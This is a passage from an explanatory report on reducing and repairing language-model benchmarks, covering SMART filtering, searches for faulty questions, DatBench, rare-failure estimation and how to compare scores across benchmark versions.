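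The method is less suited to a record-breaking model, because an average of five known scores cannot be higher than the best of them. If the best existing model scores 80% and a new one scores 90%, the nearest-model prediction will be at least 10 points too low. Blending in the new model's own results reduces this bias. But the method uses existing models to set how much weight those results get, and the neighbours may predict existing models' scores much better than a record-breaking model's.

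### Tests on later releases

None of these studies chose a subset and then tested it on models released afterwards. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt separated models by accuracy, so a target model could be older than its source models. Habba and colleagues simulated the arrival of new datasets, not new models. Helm and colleagues excluded every model from the target's developer. This is a useful test of unfamiliar models, but models newer than the target could still be used to predict its results if they came from other developers. Huang replayed completed results and made no claim about future agents.

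The BenchPress study, described in the section on benchmark suites, split models by release date, but it used each new model's scores on five whole benchmarks, so it did not test whether a subset of items still works on newer models. An evaluator with a response matrix and the models' release dates could test this without evaluating more models. They would choose the subset using only models released before a cutoff date, then compare it with random subsets of the same size on models released later.

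## Removing questions in order to change the benchmark

The subsets in the last three sections are meant to reproduce the full benchmark's result, but sometimes researchers remove questions because they no longer trust that result. Ling and colleagues call this repair and treat a repaired benchmark as a new one that needs its own validation. Rank correlation with the old benchmark is then a poor measure of the repair's success, since a good repair may change the ranking.

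The effect on scores depends on which questions are removed. Suppose we add two easy questions to the small table from the first section, and all four models pass both.

| Questions kept | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 100% | 57% | 71% | 43% |
| All but the two easy ones | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| All but the two repeats of the train problem | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
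| Neither the easy ones nor the repeats | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Removing the easy questions lowers every score except A's perfect one, and the order stays A, C, B, D. Removing the repeats puts B ahead of C. In general, if every model passes a share $e$ of the questions, removing them turns a score $s$ into

$$s' = \frac{s - e}{1 - e}.$$

Every gap between models grows by a factor of $1/(1-e)$, so the ranking stays the same. But the wider gaps are not stronger evidence, because a paired comparison of two models depends on the questions that only one of them passes, and all of those are still in the benchmark.

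### SMART filtering

In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) combined several ways of removing questions and tested them on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the science benchmark ARC. They first removed exact copies, along with MMLU's 895 questions on moral scenarios, which differ in form from the rest. They then applied three filters independently.

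The first filter removes easy questions, defined as those that seven strong open models all answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. The researchers kept a random tenth of these in case a future model failed them. The second filter removes questions that all seven models answer just as confidently from the answer options alone. The researchers call these contaminated, meaning the models probably saw them in training, although some options may reveal the answer.

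The third filter targets similar questions. It embeds each question together with its options and groups questions whose embeddings are closer than a set distance. It then deletes a random half of each group. This leaves one question from a pair but five from a group of ten, so the filter reduces the extra weight of large groups without removing it.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Easy | Contaminated | Similar | Removed in total |
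|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 68.9% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 43.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 0% | 8.9% | 34.3% |

The three benchmarks shrank by 48% on average, mostly because of the first filter. The percentages overlap because a question can be both easy and similar to another. Subtracting the other steps from the total shows that questions that only the similarity filter removed made up between 0.8% and 4.5% of ARC, at most 3.3% of MMLU and about 6.6% of CommonsenseQA.

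This is the closest thing to a direct test of pruning near-duplicates, but Gupta and colleagues did not rank the models after the similarity filter alone. The scores suggest that the filter had little effect. Qwen2-72B was one of the seven models used to define the easy questions, so it answered all of them correctly. By the formula above, removing only those questions would lower its ARC score from 93.9% to 82.9%. Its actual score after all the steps was 83.0%. The same calculation comes within half a point of the actual score on CommonsenseQA and within about a point on MMLU.

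Filtering barely changed the order of the 29 models. Kendall's τ was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks, which on ARC means that about 10 of the 406 pairs of models changed places. Before filtering, Qwen-7B-Chat led the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B-it by 76.4% to 73.8%. After filtering, Qwen-7B-Chat trailed by 51.8% to 53.1%. The published scores imply that Qwen-7B-Chat answered about 87% of the removed questions correctly and Gemma-7B-it about 83%. Questions that are easy for strong models can still separate weak ones, so removing them is only guaranteed to preserve the order if every ranked model answers them correctly.

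The filter also puts the seven models that defined "easy" at a disadvantage. An eighth model could match Qwen2-72B's 93.9% on ARC by answering 98% of the easy questions correctly and doing better on the rest. Removing the easy questions would then lower its score to 86.5%, compared with 82.9% for Qwen2-72B. Gupta and colleagues chose models from different organisations to avoid favouring any one of them, but that does not prevent this effect.

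Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. Professional law's questions were harder, so it lost only 13% of them, while high-school government and politics lost 73%. This raised law's share of MMLU from 11% to 17%, though nobody had decided to give law more weight.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

To test whether the filtered benchmarks were better, Gupta and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers and their votes determine each model's Elo rating. The table shows the Pearson correlation between accuracy and Elo rating across the 29 models. The last column is for random subsets of the same size as the filtered benchmarks.

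| Benchmark | Original | SMART | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Only ARC shows a clear gain in correlation with Arena. The correlation fell slightly on CommonsenseQA, where the similarity filter by itself had the largest effect. The ARC gain may also have little to do with a better ranking. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. On the full ARC, the strong models cluster around 90%, and filtering spreads them out, which could raise the correlation even if no models changed places. A rank correlation with Arena would have tested the order better.

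Agreement with Arena is still useful evidence, because Arena's votes come from different prompts than the benchmark's. A filter cannot improve the correlation just by keeping the benchmark's repeated questions, as it could if it were compared with the full benchmark's ranking. But Arena measures which answers people prefer when they ask whatever questions they happen to have. Those questions can also repeat one another, and people may prefer an answer for its style, so a better test of school science could agree with Arena less.

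### Faulty questions

Gupta and colleagues warn that filtering out easy questions can leave a higher proportion of faulty ones. If 5% of ARC's questions had wrong answer keys and the filters removed none of them, these questions would make up 16% of the filtered set. The researchers tried to find wrong keys by looking for questions that all the top models confidently got wrong. Nearly half of the MMLU questions they found this way had correct keys, so they left this step out.

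*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* presents a more successful search for flawed questions. If a benchmark's average score sums up a model's ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each question. The researchers looked for questions that broke this pattern, using each question's correlations with the other questions and with the total score. Reviewers then checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the questions they checked were flawed.

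Some questions were ambiguous, some had wrong answer keys, and on others the automatic grader made mistakes. On a GSM8K question about the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that usually writes prices with two decimals could repeatedly lose marks this way, even if its arithmetic is good.

Such faults can greatly change a ranking. The paper cites DeepSeek-R1, which ranked third from last on GSM8K before another team revised the benchmark and second afterwards. GSM8K is so easy for strong models that a few questions can decide most of the order. Suppose a benchmark has 950 valid questions and 50 faulty ones, and two models each pass 98% of the valid ones. If one model fails 30 of the faulty questions and the other fails 10, their scores differ by two percentage points, which could be enough to separate the top of the table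 from the bottom.

Estimates of how many GSM8K questions are faulty vary. A summary by Stanford AI Lab gives an error rate of 5%, or 88 questions, but 88 is 9% of the 997 questions in the analysis. Those 88 include only questions that are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Reviewers who also counted grading errors judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, nearly all because of the grader.

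Searching for faults in this way will not find duplicates, because two copies of a question correlate strongly with each other, which makes both look sound. A valid question can also look faulty if it tests a skill that few other questions cover. For example, this search might well flag questions from the BFCL category whose scores correlate negatively with those of most other categories. This is a good reason for people to review flagged questions before deleting them.

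Correcting many questions can also leave the model rankings largely unchanged. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The number of faulty questions therefore affects a ranking less than whether those questions lower some models' scores more than others'.

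### Keeping the questions that separate models

In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 33 vision-language datasets using results from 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones where possible, and removed questions that models could answer without seeing the image. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, check the questions that all 27 models had failed, and removed those it found faulty. Finally, they kept the questions whose results correlated most closely with the models' overall performance.

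On general questions about images, the models scored between 10% and 65% on DatBench, compared with between 65% and 80% originally. Joshi and colleagues attribute the wider range to the final step, but it may come mostly from removing the 72% of these questions that models could answer without the image. If every model had scored about 86% on the removed questions, scores of 10% and 65% on the rest would produce the original overall scores of 65% and 80%.

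Among the other skills, scores for counting objects rose because wrong labels had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, while scores for reading charts and locating objects stayed about the same. The models broadly kept their order across the nine skills, but Joshi and colleagues rightly call rank correlation a "low-bar" test for models that differ so much in size.

They prefer to add up the questions' correlations with overall performance. By this measure, the best 40% of the questions on reading documents account for about 90% of the full set's total, while a random 40% accounts for less than half. This comparison favours their method, which selects questions by the same correlations that the measure adds up. They also calculated the correlations on the same 27 models they used to choose the questions.

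Choosing questions this way can favour duplicates. In the small table's original five questions, the train problem and its paraphrase each have a correlation of 0.85 with the total score, while the anatomy and contract-law questions each have a correlation of 0.51. An evaluator who kept the two questions with the highest correlations would keep only the train problem and its paraphrase. Their correlations are high partly because each one contributes to the total used to judge the other. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such redundancy.

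### Questions that every model passes

It makes sense for a leaderboard to retire questions that provide little information about current models, as Li and colleagues recommend in *DualEval*. In a safety test, however, such questions can show that a new model has become worse. Suppose every current model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, and a new version consistently complies with ten of them. The full test would catch this, but a random subset of 50 requests would miss all ten failures about 35% of the time.

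DatBench reserves up to 20% of its questions for valid ones that every model fails. These questions leave room to measure future progress but do not help detect a decline. To detect one, a maintainer could move the questions that every model passes into a separate regression test. This test would not affect the ranking, and the maintainer could run it only before releases.

Models with perfect scores on such questions can still differ in how often they fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, created about 100,000 variants of each of nine GSM8K templates by changing names and numbers. They tested three small models and took the majority vote of several answers to each variant. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, 2.4 times as often. On a test of 1,319 questions, the length of GSM8K, models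 with these failure rates would get a perfect score about 72% and 44% of the time, respectively.

The failures were concentrated in a few variants. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Another template is about sugar and water in coffee, and 86% of the Qwen model's failures on it came when the ratio called for one part of water. The model tended to treat that part as a measuring cup and convert it into teaspoons.

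This is a strong argument against always treating variants of a template as interchangeable. One juggling problem may be as good as another for ranking models, but an evaluator who kept just one would probably miss the fraction that caused most of the failures.

Finding rare failures by random testing is expensive. Detecting the difference between those two models 80% of the time would take about 50,000 variants per model. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size, an evaluator would need about ten million. Kim and colleagues reduce the cost by first learning which values tend to cause failures and then testing those values more often. Their estimate of the failure rate is

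$$\frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots + w_n x_n}{n}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, and $x_j$ is 1 if the model fails test $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is $p_j/q_j$, where $p_j$ is the variant's chance of selection if all variants are equally likely and $q_j$ is its chance under the new sampling plan. If a variant is ten times as likely to be selected under the new plan, a failure on it counts one tenth as much. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. The method usually needed less than half as many tests as random sampling for the same precision, and in one case it needed only 1/156 as many. It worked best when the failures were most concentrated.

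Kim and colleagues tested only maths problems, and safety failures may be less concentrated. In their safety example, GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, which still leaves 559 violations per million queries. That rate applies to queries like those in the tests, which are probably more provocative than everyday ones.

### Comparing scores before and after a change

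Scores from different versions of a benchmark are easy to misread when compared. SMART filtering lowered Qwen2-72B's MMLU score from 84.1% to 74.3%. A newer model that scored 80% on the filtered version would look worse than Qwen2-72B if compared with its original score, although the newer model would be 5.7 points ahead on the filtered version.

If a maintainer removes only questions that every model passes, the formula at the start of this section converts old scores exactly. No such formula exists for removing repeated questions, which in the first table raises B's score from 57% to 80% and lowers C's from 71% to 60%. The maintainer then has to rescore the older models, and the amount of work depends on the change.

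| Change to the benchmark | What older models need |
|---|---|
| Removing a question | A new average from their saved results on each question |
| Correcting an answer key or grader | Regrading of their saved answers |
| Rewording a question | New answers to that question |
| Changing the prompt format, tools or token limit | A full rerun |

A maintainer should number and date each version and list every question removed or corrected, with the reason. If models' results guided the choice of questions, the maintainer should name those models, because the selection can favour or penalise them. The maintainer should also publish scores for the same older models on the old and new versions. These models should include weak ones and ones not used in the selection, since filtering can affect them differently.

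Ling and colleagues add that evaluators should keep prompts, sampling settings, judges and the software around an agent fixed when they compare a reduced benchmark with the full one. They recommend assessing any change to these separately. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of a change in score comes from the pruning. They also say the full benchmark should remain available, because researchers still need full results to compare new models with older leaderboards and papers.

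Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* is a good example of such a record, with a dated log of changes to the retired version. In November 2025, for instance, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, changed the version number to 1.1.0 and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Readers can tell from the version number that those scores shouldn't be compared directly with scores from before the change.
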